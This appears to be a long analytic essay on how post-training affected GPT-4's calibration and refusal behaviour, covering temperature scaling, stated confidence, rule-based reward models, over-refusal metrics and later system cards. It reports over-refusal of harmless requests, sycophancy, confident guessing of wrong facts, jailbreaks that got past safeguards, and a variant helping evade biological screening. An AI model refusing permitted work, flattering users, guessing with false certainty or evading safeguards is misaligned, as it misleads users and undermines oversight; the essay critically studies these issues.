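OpenAI's plot shows only one model before and after post-training, so it can't show whether preference training always damages calibration or whether developers can repair the damage. Anthropic's researchers had already found some encouraging evidence in 2022 that they can.

### Repairing the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired their RLHF model by raising its temperature, *T*, which divides the raw scores, *z*, before they become probabilities:

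$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly among the answers. A temperature of 2.5 worked on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the model's probabilities in much the same way on all of them. But this was a quick experiment, and Kadavath and colleagues published calibration curves for it but no expected calibration errors. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't correct.

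In the earlier example of 100 invented answers, reward training raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.28. If each question has only two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the ECE to about 0.11. Some error remains because the training multiplied all the odds by the same factor, while a higher temperature reduces large odds by a greater factor than small ones.

Choosing a temperature requires questions with known answers, and a temperature that suits one kind of question may not suit another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks, on four open chat models picked partly for their poor calibration. They chose each model's temperature once on questions of the same kind and once on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. They also tried their own method, CALM, which retrains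 the model, also on Alpaca. The table gives the ECE in each case.

| Model | No adjustment | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Adjusting a single number, fitted on similar questions, brought every model's expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.06. Fitting it on Alpaca instead made calibration worse for two of the four models. A company that uses a model for one narrow task can therefore repair its calibration easily, but the same fix may not work for a general assistant like ChatGPT, because people ask it questions of every kind.

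CALM rewards a model for spreading its probability more evenly, as long as it still fits its training answers. It improved calibration for all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead predicted a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods and kept the gains from RLHF.

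A low ECE after such a repair doesn't prove that the confidence scores are useful, just as the forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but no help. Researchers measure usefulness with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores carry no information, and 1 means they separate right from wrong perfectly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that reinforcement learning lowered the average AUROC of one model's token probabilities on mathematics tests from 0.796 to 0.749. The training destroyed only a little of the information, so a developer could still use the scores to pick out doubtful answers.

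Blending a post-trained model with its base model can also raise accuracy, which adjusting the temperature can't do. Hu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Giving the base model 10% of the weight cut the ECE from 0.198 to 0.074, and accuracy rose slightly, from 50.7% to 51.0%. The benefit grew with model size. The best blends of the Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters scored more than four percentage points higher on MMLU-Pro than the post-trained versions. An equal mix was a good default.

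Blending needs no further training, but it requires both sets of weights, so only OpenAI could try it on GPT-4. Hu and colleagues' toxicity results showed that it also brings back some of what safety training removed.

### Confidence stated in words

Most users can't see a commercial model's probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the models' probabilities with their stated confidence for GPT-4, ChatGPT, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

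Several companies did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and treated the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's probability. They then asked the model for an answer and the probability that it was right. In other versions, they asked for four guesses, each with its own probability, or for a phrase such as "likely" or "almost certain" instead of a number. They measured GPT-4's calibration by its expected calibration error (ECE).

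| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Number stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Number stated for the best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, converted using GPT-4's record on other questions | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence as a number improved its calibration on all three tests, and asking it for four guesses helped much more on the two harder tests. Psychologists have found that considering alternatives also makes people less overconfident.

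The phrases did best on the harder tests, partly because the researchers had worked out how often GPT-4 was right when it used each one. An ordinary user has to guess what "likely" means. When Tian and colleagues instead used the probabilities that 123 survey respondents had assigned to the phrases, the ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.241.

The confidence a model states could therefore supply the information that Paul Christiano's defense of RLHF depends on, at least for trivia questions, where GPT-4's stated confidence was off by only about two percentage points on average. On TruthfulQA, it was off by 35 points. Stated confidence also isn't better calibrated for every model. On both SciQ and TruthfulQA, Claude 1's stated confidence was slightly worse calibrated than the confidence estimated from its samples.

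Tian and colleagues did not test GPT-4's base model, and agreement among samples is a different measure from the letter probabilities in OpenAI's plot. So their results don't show how much of the lost calibration the stated numbers recovered.

Later results are less favorable to stated confidence. On the mathematics tests in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, the model's stated confidence had an average expected calibration error of 0.435 before reinforcement learning, compared with 0.311 for its token probabilities. After reinforcement learning, its stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.532, where 0.5 is chance.

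*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* traces the problem to the reward models used in PPO, which gave higher scores to responses that expressed high confidence, regardless of their quality. One proposed remedy adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training examples, so that the reward depends on whether the stated confidence fits the answer. This reduced calibration error while keeping performance close to that of standard PPO.

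*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured a related bias in a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. On average, plainly worded answers scored 4.03, emphatic answers 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. Even at the highest temperature, language models used emphatic wording more often than hedges. The fix that worked on Anthropic's model can therefore correct a model's probabilities without making its prose less confident.

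Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated if developers reward calibration directly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* had a model state its confidence after each answer and rewarded the two separately. It rewarded answers for being right, and confidence for being closer to a target that combined whether that answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. The average ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for stated confidence after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy did not suffer. Combining the two rewards instead gave an ECE of 0.258 and lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

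### Cases where calibration did not get worse

At least one published result points in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 500 grade-school mathematics problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.65 for the base model and 0.28 for the tuned one.

The type of question is a likelier reason for this than the model's small size, because Hu and colleagues found a large loss of calibration in even smaller models. Gemma-3-1B's ECE on MMLU-Pro, for example, rose from 0.07 to 0.66. Base models are best calibrated on questions with lettered options, and Nakkiran and colleagues had found them poorly calibrated when they reasoned through mathematics problems. Cataneo's base model was poorly calibrated to begin with, so its calibration could not get much worse.

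ECE can also fall just because a model gets more answers right. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on average but right only 5% of the time, perhaps because it often fails to finish a solution. Its ECE would be at least 0.65. If the tuned version is 88% confident and right 60% of the time, its ECE could be as low as 0.28. Its score would be much better, but a user who trusts it would still run into many confident errors. I invented these confidence and accuracy figures to match Cataneo's ECEs, and the real ones may be quite different.

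*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* contains a real example of this effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Average accuracy across five tests rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Calibration also improved by the usual measure, with the ECE of the model's token probabilities falling from 0.311 to 0.248.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that it had made the model more overconfident. On AIME24, average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Average positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's definition, PCE can't be higher than ECE for the same answers and bins, so the published figures must come from some other calculation, perhaps an average over the overconfident answers alone. This makes them harder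 to interpret than the rise in confidence.

The high starting ECE is also not evidence that pre-training left the model poorly calibrated. The researchers call Qwen3-8B their base model, but they ran it in "non-thinking" mode, a feature of the released assistant, which had apparently already been through post-training. The experiment therefore shows what more reinforcement learning does to such a model.

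In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) deliberately tried to cause a loss of calibration. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sahoo fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on trivia questions with a wrong answer planted in the prompt. The model gained a point for agreeing with that answer, lost a point for contradicting it, and earned up to half a point extra for expressing certainty.

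Sahoo tested the model on 1,000 MMLU questions after 750 training steps. The ECE had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, well within chance variation (*p* = 0.38). Sahoo acknowledged this but still used the word "collapse" in the title. When Sahoo then applied a more flexible version of temperature scaling to both models, the ECE fell to 0.042 for the model trained for sycophancy and to 0.060 for the original, so the sycophantic model ended up slightly better calibrated.

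This is only weak evidence that sycophancy training is harmless, because the training may not have worked well. In a check beforehand, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo thought its earlier instruction training had made it resistant. A fairer test would first confirm that the model had become sycophantic, then measure calibration.

The claim that preference training always harms calibration is therefore too strong. The harm is very consistent when base and post-trained models are compared on multiple-choice questions, as OpenAI did. For longer answers, the result depends on the task, how researchers measure confidence, and how much the training also improves accuracy.

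### Calibration and guessing

Some loss of calibration may even be desirable. Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-calibrated base model must make factual errors, even if its training text contains none. Their bound is

$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and err_iiv is how often the model would misclassify statements as valid or invalid if its own probabilities were used to classify them. The fraction is the ratio of valid outputs to plausible errors, and is usually small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold.

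Birthdays illustrate this because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model can spread its probability sensibly over the possible dates and still state a false one whenever someone asks. A model can avoid such errors only if it is badly calibrated (a large δ), for instance because post-training has taught it to answer "I don't know" more often than its training text does.

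This does little to justify the change in GPT-4's calibration plot, however. For multiple-choice questions with no "I don't know" option, Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on the error rate that omits the calibration term, so giving up calibration on such questions does not lower the minimum error rate.

To discourage the guessing that most benchmarks reward, Kalai and colleagues proposed to change the scoring. Each question would name a confidence target *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

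$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and a model that is 60% sure should answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the same model should abstain. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

The SAT, AP and GRE exams all once penalized wrong answers, but OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF counted only right answers. Kalai and colleagues wanted developers to state the target in the instructions and add it to well-known benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. They argued that separate hallucination tests would have little effect as long as the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

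A model could do well under this scoring without stating a probability, as long as it answers when its chance of being right is above the target and abstains when it is below. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration and leave open whether existing models have it.

### What developers report about current models

Developers of many of the best-known models since GPT-4 have not published a comparable calibration result. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviews the technical reports and model cards of nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. These documents contain results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but no calibration results. The paper names GPT-4's technical report as a notable exception.

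The review is meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. It also does not measure the models' calibration, which could be better or worse than GPT-4's. The missing evidence is a comparison like the one OpenAI made in 2023, between a leading model and its base version on the same questions. Independent researchers mostly can't make that comparison themselves because companies rarely let outsiders use the base versions of their leading models.

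Outsiders can still test how a released model behaves. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differences between the dates showed that the model was guessing, but someone who asked once would have seen only a precise date.

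### Overreliance

How much the loss of calibration matters in practice depends on what people do with a model's answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 discussed this under the heading of overreliance, which means trusting a model so much that mistakes go unnoticed. GPT-4 still made up facts, and its errors were often more convincing than those of earlier GPT models, partly because it had an authoritative tone and often mixed false statements with accurate details.

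OpenAI expected overreliance to grow as models improved, because people check less when they find fewer mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and its users check half of its answers. If checking always finds the error, 10% of the answers are unnoticed errors. If a better model is wrong 12% of the time but users check only a tenth of its answers, almost 11% are unnoticed errors.

Well-placed expressions of doubt would help people decide what to check. *Relying on the Unreliable* also found that people relied on emphatic answers 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and hedged ones only 10%. These figures suggest that a model can seem confident without claiming certainty.

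OpenAI used hedging language in GPT-4 as one defense against overreliance, but some of its early studies suggested that hedging may itself encourage overreliance, because users come to trust a model that seems cautious. Users may also stop paying attention to the hedges over time. OpenAI published no data from these studies, so it is hard to know how large the effect was.

The effect is plausible, though, and it would be worst if the hedges were in the wrong places. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 15 of them wrong, and hedges on 20. A user checks every hedged answer and trusts the rest. If 12 of the errors are among the hedged answers, only 3 remain in the 80 that the user trusts. If the hedges fall at random, about 12 errors remain, so about 15% of the trusted answers are wrong, the same rate as with no hedging. In both cases the user checks 20 answers and has the same reason to feel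 careful.

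## The reported 82 percent fall in responses to disallowed requests

OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 to refuse disallowed requests, whereas the damage to the model's calibration was a side effect of post-training. OpenAI achieved the 82% fall in responses to disallowed requests by using GPT-4 to grade its own answers during training.

### How the rule-based reward models worked

OpenAI began with ordinary RLHF, telling its labelers to reward refusals to certain kinds of prompt. This made the model much safer, but OpenAI found that where the instructions to labelers were unclear, the model might give advice on committing crimes or refuse an innocent request.

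Rule-based reward models (RBRMs) supplied a second, more specific grade. On a subset of the training prompts, reinforcement learning went roughly as follows:

1. The model in training writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A GPT-4 classifier receives the answer, a rubric written by a person and, in some cases, the prompt.
3. The classifier chooses the category in the rubric that fits the answer.
4. The training program turns that category into a reward, which counts alongside the ordinary reward model's score.

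The classifier is "zero-shot", meaning it works from the rubric without graded examples. OpenAI's shortest sample rubric has four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (evasive or rambling, for instance), an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal.

A longer rubric, which OpenAI published in part, has 18 categories. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the answer is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains harmful content. Category A is for refusals that only apologize and say the model is unable to help, without giving reasons or mentioning safety, laws or policies. Other categories separate extremist material presented without context from milder or purely descriptive treatment of harmful subjects.

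In the published example, the classifier puts "My apologies, but I'm unable to assist with that" in category A. Under the rubric, the apology should start with "I", so a strict grader might have objected. The classifier also has to write its letter before its reasoning, so the reasoning can't affect the choice. These details don't matter for such an obvious refusal but could in borderline cases. GPT-4's published refusal to explain how to make a bomb mentions illegal activities, which isn't allowed in category A. OpenAI wrote several rubrics for different kinds of content, so another one may have applied to that response.

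The reward for each category of answer depended on the prompt. OpenAI rewarded refusals when a prompt asked for something harmful, and answers that didn't refuse when the prompt was known to be safe. Sorting the prompts correctly was therefore as important as grading the answers. Most of the prompts came from consenting users, and others came from OpenAI's adversarial testers, language models and existing datasets. OpenAI sorted them using human reviewers, its Moderation API (a service that flags harmful text) and GPT-4.

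The new grade also had to be large enough to change the model's behavior, because the ordinary reward model sometimes preferred the wrong answer. OpenAI did not publish its formula, but the simplest way to combine the two scores is

$$R=r_{RM}+w\,r_{RBRM}$$

where *w* is the weight on the rule-based grade. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives a detailed harmful answer 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point, while the rule-based grade is −1 for the harmful answer and +1 for the refusal. The totals are 3 − *w* and 1 + *w*, so the refusal wins only if *w* is greater than 1. With a weight of 0.5, the model would still earn more by answering. A very large weight is risky too, since one misfiled prompt would then push the model hard in the wrong direction.

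OpenAI wrote that it computed the "optimal" weights for overcoming the reward model's undesired preferences, but did not give the weights or explain how it judged them optimal. It also rewrote some of the ranking data that conflicted with the rubrics.

PPO is also limited to reinforcing answers the model produces. If the model almost never refuses in the desired style, there is almost nothing to reward. This is why OpenAI had added synthetic refusals to the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

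### Harmless prompts and over-refusal

A model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse anything that looked suspicious, and GPT-4-early already tended to do this. OpenAI gave the example of a request for help finding cheap cigarettes, which its policies allowed. The early version refused on the grounds that its programming did not let it help people obtain illegal or harmful products. The later version suggested discount shops, duty-free stores, online sellers and Native American reservations, where tobacco is often untaxed.

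The known-safe prompts pushed GPT-4 toward answers like the second one. For finer distinctions, OpenAI had its models rewrite disallowed requests into "boundary prompts", which stay as close as possible to the original without asking for anything disallowed. For example, a question about how to poison a neighbor's dog might become one about which foods are poisonous to dogs. The RBRMs then checked that GPT-4 did not refuse the new version. Since both questions mention poison, the model can't answer both appropriately by reacting to that word alone.

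The example also shows a limit of the method. Someone who wants to harm the dog could ask the harmless question, and a rule based on the content of the request would allow the answer.

OpenAI also wanted to reduce over-refusal so that users would take refusals seriously. People who keep getting pointless refusals may learn to disregard refusals in general.

### The reported results

OpenAI gave three headline figures for GPT-4's safety, but published the underlying rates for only one of them.

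| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to requests for disallowed content | Not stated | Not stated | 82% lower |
| Answers to sensitive requests that follow policy | Not stated | Not stated | "29% more often" |
| Toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts | 6.48% | 0.73% | 89% lower (calculated from the rates) |

RealToxicityPrompts is a public collection of about 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, which researchers use to measure how often a model produces toxic text. GPT-3.5 did so about 6.5 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 0.7 percent. This is the easiest of the three results to interpret, though OpenAI did not explain how it judged toxicity. An assistant may also respond to a fragment by asking what the user wants, which lowers its toxicity score but is little evidence of how it would handle a hostile request.

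The 82% figure means little without a starting rate. If GPT-3.5 had responded to 40% of the disallowed requests, a purely hypothetical figure, GPT-4 would have responded to

$$40\%\times(1-0.82)=7.2\%$$

or 72 in every 1,000. From a starting rate of 5%, the same cut would leave 0.9%. The system card has a bar chart of incorrect behavior, but no values on the bars. Its axis stops at 50%, so if the 82% comes from that chart, GPT-4's rate can't have been above 9%.

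The "29% more often" in the second result could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If GPT-3.5 had followed OpenAI's policies on 60% of sensitive requests, for example, GPT-4 would have followed them on 77.4% under the first reading and 89% under the second, so the first leaves about twice as many errors. GPT-3.5 must have done rather badly either way. Since GPT-4's rate can't exceed 100%, GPT-3.5 followed the policies on at most 77.5% of these requests if the increase is relative, and at most 71% if it is in percentage points.

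It is also unclear what counted as an error. OpenAI gave medical advice and self-harm as examples of sensitive requests, but alongside them it cited the sample answers about cigarettes. The caption for those answers was about reducing refusals on allowed prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4 refusing fewer allowed requests.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Because GPT-4 also had a new base model, the comparison with GPT-3.5 can't isolate the effect of the safety training. Testing GPT-4-early on the same prompts would have helped. Suppose again that GPT-4-launch responded to 7.2% of the disallowed requests. If GPT-4-early had responded to 20%, the later safety work would have cut the rate by 64%; if it had responded to 60%, by 88%. The higher rate is quite possible, because GPT-4-early had received little safety training while GPT-3.5 was already a released product.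 The 82% could therefore understate the effect of the safety work as easily as overstate it.

The chart shows two older models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI did not specify which one it meant by "GPT-3.5" in the 82% claim. In its report on users' preferences, it used "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-3.5 Turbo" for different models. It may have used the names the same way here, in which case the comparison would be with text-davinci-003.

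The prompts came from an internal set that OpenAI described only as "challenging". The precision of the result depends on how many prompts were in the set. If there were 200, and GPT-3.5 responded to 80 and GPT-4 to 14, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would be about 70% to 90%. With 2,000 prompts and nearly the same response rates, it would be 79% to 85%. In either case, a large fall would be hard to attribute to chance.

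How OpenAI chose the prompts could matter more. Two equally safe models might each respond to a random 10% of harmful requests, chosen independently. A tester who keeps only the prompts on which the older model failed will measure a rate of 100% for that model and about 10% for the newer one, an apparent fall of 90% with no improvement. Real models tend to fail on many of the same prompts, so the distortion would usually be smaller. Nothing in the GPT-4 system card shows whether OpenAI selected its 2023 prompts this way. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does warn readers about the effect, explaining that older models score worse on one set of attacks, as expected, because the attacks were designed to defeat them.

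The grading is another weak point, because OpenAI did not identify the grader for the incorrect-behavior rates. If it was a GPT-4 classifier with a rubric similar to the one used in training, the test would have counted as successes any bad answers that the model had learned to get past such a classifier. OpenAI also reported how often its Moderation API flagged the models' answers, and GPT-4-launch again did much better than its predecessors. But OpenAI had used the same API to sort the training prompts, and a classifier of this kind may flag a refusal that quotes a slur and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language.

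A single rate also gives equal weight to a tasteless joke and a working recipe for a weapon. The same words can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. OpenAI's example is "I will kill you", which is undesirable in a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story.

The most serious omission is how often GPT-4 refused harmless requests. A model that refused every request would have shown a 100% fall. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on harmless prompts to prevent over-refusal, and its classifiers could tell a refusal from an answer, so it had the means to count the harmless requests that GPT-4 refused. The cigarette example shows an improvement on only one question, and OpenAI noted that the model might not always respond the same way.

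### Fitting the rules to the reward

OpenAI later published a more developed version of the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which starts from the instructions a company would write for human graders. When the model should refuse a request outright, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a short apology with a statement that it can't comply, takes off a point for each flaw, such as judgmental language, and gives 1 point to a refusal that contains disallowed content.

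The newer method breaks such rules into propositions, which are statements that may be true or false of an answer, such as "the answer is judgmental". Researchers then fit a function that turns these into a safety reward, and add it to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. In its simplest form, the total is

$$R=r_{helpful}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where φ_i is 1 if proposition *i* is true and 0 if it is false, and *w_i* is its weight. The fitting looks for weights that put the answers in the order the rules require. In the invented example below, the weights are −2 for judgmental language and −6 for disallowed content.

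| Answer to a harmful request | Helpfulness score | Judgmental? | Disallowed content? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5 | No | Yes | −1 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 2 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 1 | No | No | 1 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank these answers in exactly the wrong order, and the two weights reverse that order. In 2023, OpenAI had to rewrite ranking data that contradicted its rubrics. Training a reward model only on helpfulness avoids some of that conflict because a separate part of the reward covers the safety rules. Developers can then change a rule and refit the weights without asking people to rank thousands of answers again.

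### Reporting both kinds of error

By February 2025, OpenAI was reporting unsafe answers and over-refusals side by side, as in the GPT-4.5 system card. The card's table gives a safety score, which is the share of answers that were not unsafe, and a compliance score, which is the share of harmless requests the model carried out.

| Test | Score | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal evaluation | Safety | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
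| Standard refusal evaluation | Compliance | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Challenging refusal evaluation | Safety | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| WildChat | Safety | 0.945 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | Compliance | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

On the standard evaluation, GPT-4.5 gave unsafe answers only 1% of the time but failed to comply with 29% of the harmless requests, a problem that a score based only on unsafe answers would miss. The harmless requests probably resembled harmful ones, so the 29% figure doesn't tell us how often users were refused in ordinary conversations.

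GPT-4.5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o on the challenging prompts but complied slightly less often with the harmless ones in XSTest. The reasoning model o1 did at least as well as both on every row, so a developer can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

The table also shows why a relative change is hard to interpret without its starting rate. Between GPT-4o and o1, unsafe answers fell from 17% to 8% on the challenging evaluation and from 2% to 1% on the standard one. The relative falls are 53% and 50%, but the first is a drop of nine percentage points and the second a drop of one.

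### From refusals to safe completions

A model trained to refuse disallowed requests often can't tell whether a request is acceptable. A person who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous may be a worried parent or may be planning self-harm. Refusing would fail the parent, but a full answer could help someone harm themselves.

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that judges whether the answer is safe instead of what the user seems to intend. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reason about OpenAI's written policies. Reinforcement learning then penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to the harm they could do and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly by, for example, suggesting a safer alternative. In the painkiller example, the model might explain the warning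 signs of an overdose and urge the user to call a poison center, without giving details that would help someone plan an overdose.

The researchers tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with the earlier model o3. The method improved safety on "dual-use" prompts, which have both harmless and harmful applications. It also made the remaining failures less severe and the answers substantially more helpful. The controlled experiments provide stronger evidence than there was for GPT-4, because a comparison between GPT-5 and o3 alone would again have mixed the effects of a new training method with those of a new model. OpenAI used the method in all of its GPT-5 models.

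OpenAI's 2023 figure measured how often a model responded to a disallowed request. Under the new approach, a response can be the right outcome as long as its content is safe, so counting responses is no longer enough to measure safety. A model could respond to many more of these requests than GPT-4 did and still be safer.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which other researchers also train models to give explanations and safer alternatives, partly because earlier research had found refusal training shallow and brittle. *ALTSTEER*'s own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive. OpenAI's sample rubrics had favored nearly the opposite. The plainest category in 2023 excluded any explanation, and the simplified rule in 2024 gave its top score to a bare apology.

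### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard evaluation, which was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. It introduced Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations based on real use. The GPT-5.6 card explains that OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

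Violation rates can be far higher on challenging prompts than in realistic conversations. From a realistic mix of conversations, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs. On challenging harassment prompts, the models compared in the GPT-5.5 card scored between 0.706 and 0.822, so 18% to 29% of their answers failed.

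The 82% fall for GPT-4 comes from difficult prompts, and OpenAI published no estimate for ordinary traffic. Neither kind of figure is better for every purpose. Most conversations have nothing to do with harassment, so a model could follow the content policy 99.95% of the time and still write abusive messages for a large share of the people who ask for them.

Grading errors have also persisted. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced a score of 0.868 for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow those translations, so the test had counted acceptable answers as failures. An outsider who saw only the score would have taken it for worse behavior.

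OpenAI had made "safe completion rate" its main measure by September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The measure covers the model's actions as well as its text, since models now browse websites and use other software for users. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety evaluations. OpenAI also plotted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reported a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on at least one with no loss on the other. Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add unnecessary and judgmental warnings. OpenAI ran the main tests without the additional safeguards used in its products, so the results reflect what the model itself had learned.

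A single refusal rate also makes less sense for Astra than it did for GPT-4. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and set stricter limits for users under 18. Astra can therefore be correct to answer a question from one person and refuse the same question from another.

These changes make it impossible to trace a trend from the 2023 result. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards. Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-5.6* that many measurements were incompatible with earlier cards for this reason. He proposed that OpenAI and Anthropic run their detailed tests on each other's models, which would at least allow comparisons between companies.

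OpenAI published its newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relayed OpenAI's statement that it had adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Refusal behavior can evidently worsen from one version to the next, even after years of work on it.

Outside testers caught a similar lapse before the release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organization SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested whether the model would help people evade biological screening. An early variant rarely refused when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

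SecureBio's variants used the same model checkpoint with different safeguards, so the change in refusals is much easier to attribute to the safeguards than GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was, although it concerns only one narrow task. The variants with full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so the lapse was in the model's own refusals, not in the complete product.

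## What the system card said safety training had not fixed

In the system card's abstract, OpenAI wrote that its safety measures prevented certain kinds of misuse but were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". OpenAI also acknowledged in the technical report, soon after giving the 82% figure, that people could still elicit bad behavior, though with more difficulty. Other caveats appear throughout the system card, some in footnotes, and most narrow a claim OpenAI made about the model.

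### Harmful answers from the released model

To illustrate its safety work, OpenAI printed seven harmful prompts with answers from GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch. GPT-4-launch refused six of them. The seventh was a request for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not take down, and GPT-4-launch wrote a polite sentence expressing dislike. In a separate example, it warned that the subject was controversial, then wrote a program that scores attractiveness by race and gender. OpenAI acknowledged in the caption that such warnings can be inadequate.

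OpenAI picked these examples by hand, so one failure in seven can't be read as an error rate. But both prompts were direct requests, which means GPT-4 could still produce disallowed content without a jailbreak.

Safety training also did not eliminate jailbreaks. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on rankings from labelers who tried to get around its safeguards, and reported that this made the model more robust but "does not fully solve" the problem. This is expected, since the training covers attacks the labelers thought of, and an attacker can look for others. OpenAI printed two exploits that worked on the released version. One used the system message, the text in which a developer tells the model what role to play before a conversation starts. OpenAI described this as among the most effective attacks at the time. It is also awkward to fix, because developers want a model that takes on the role they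 give it.

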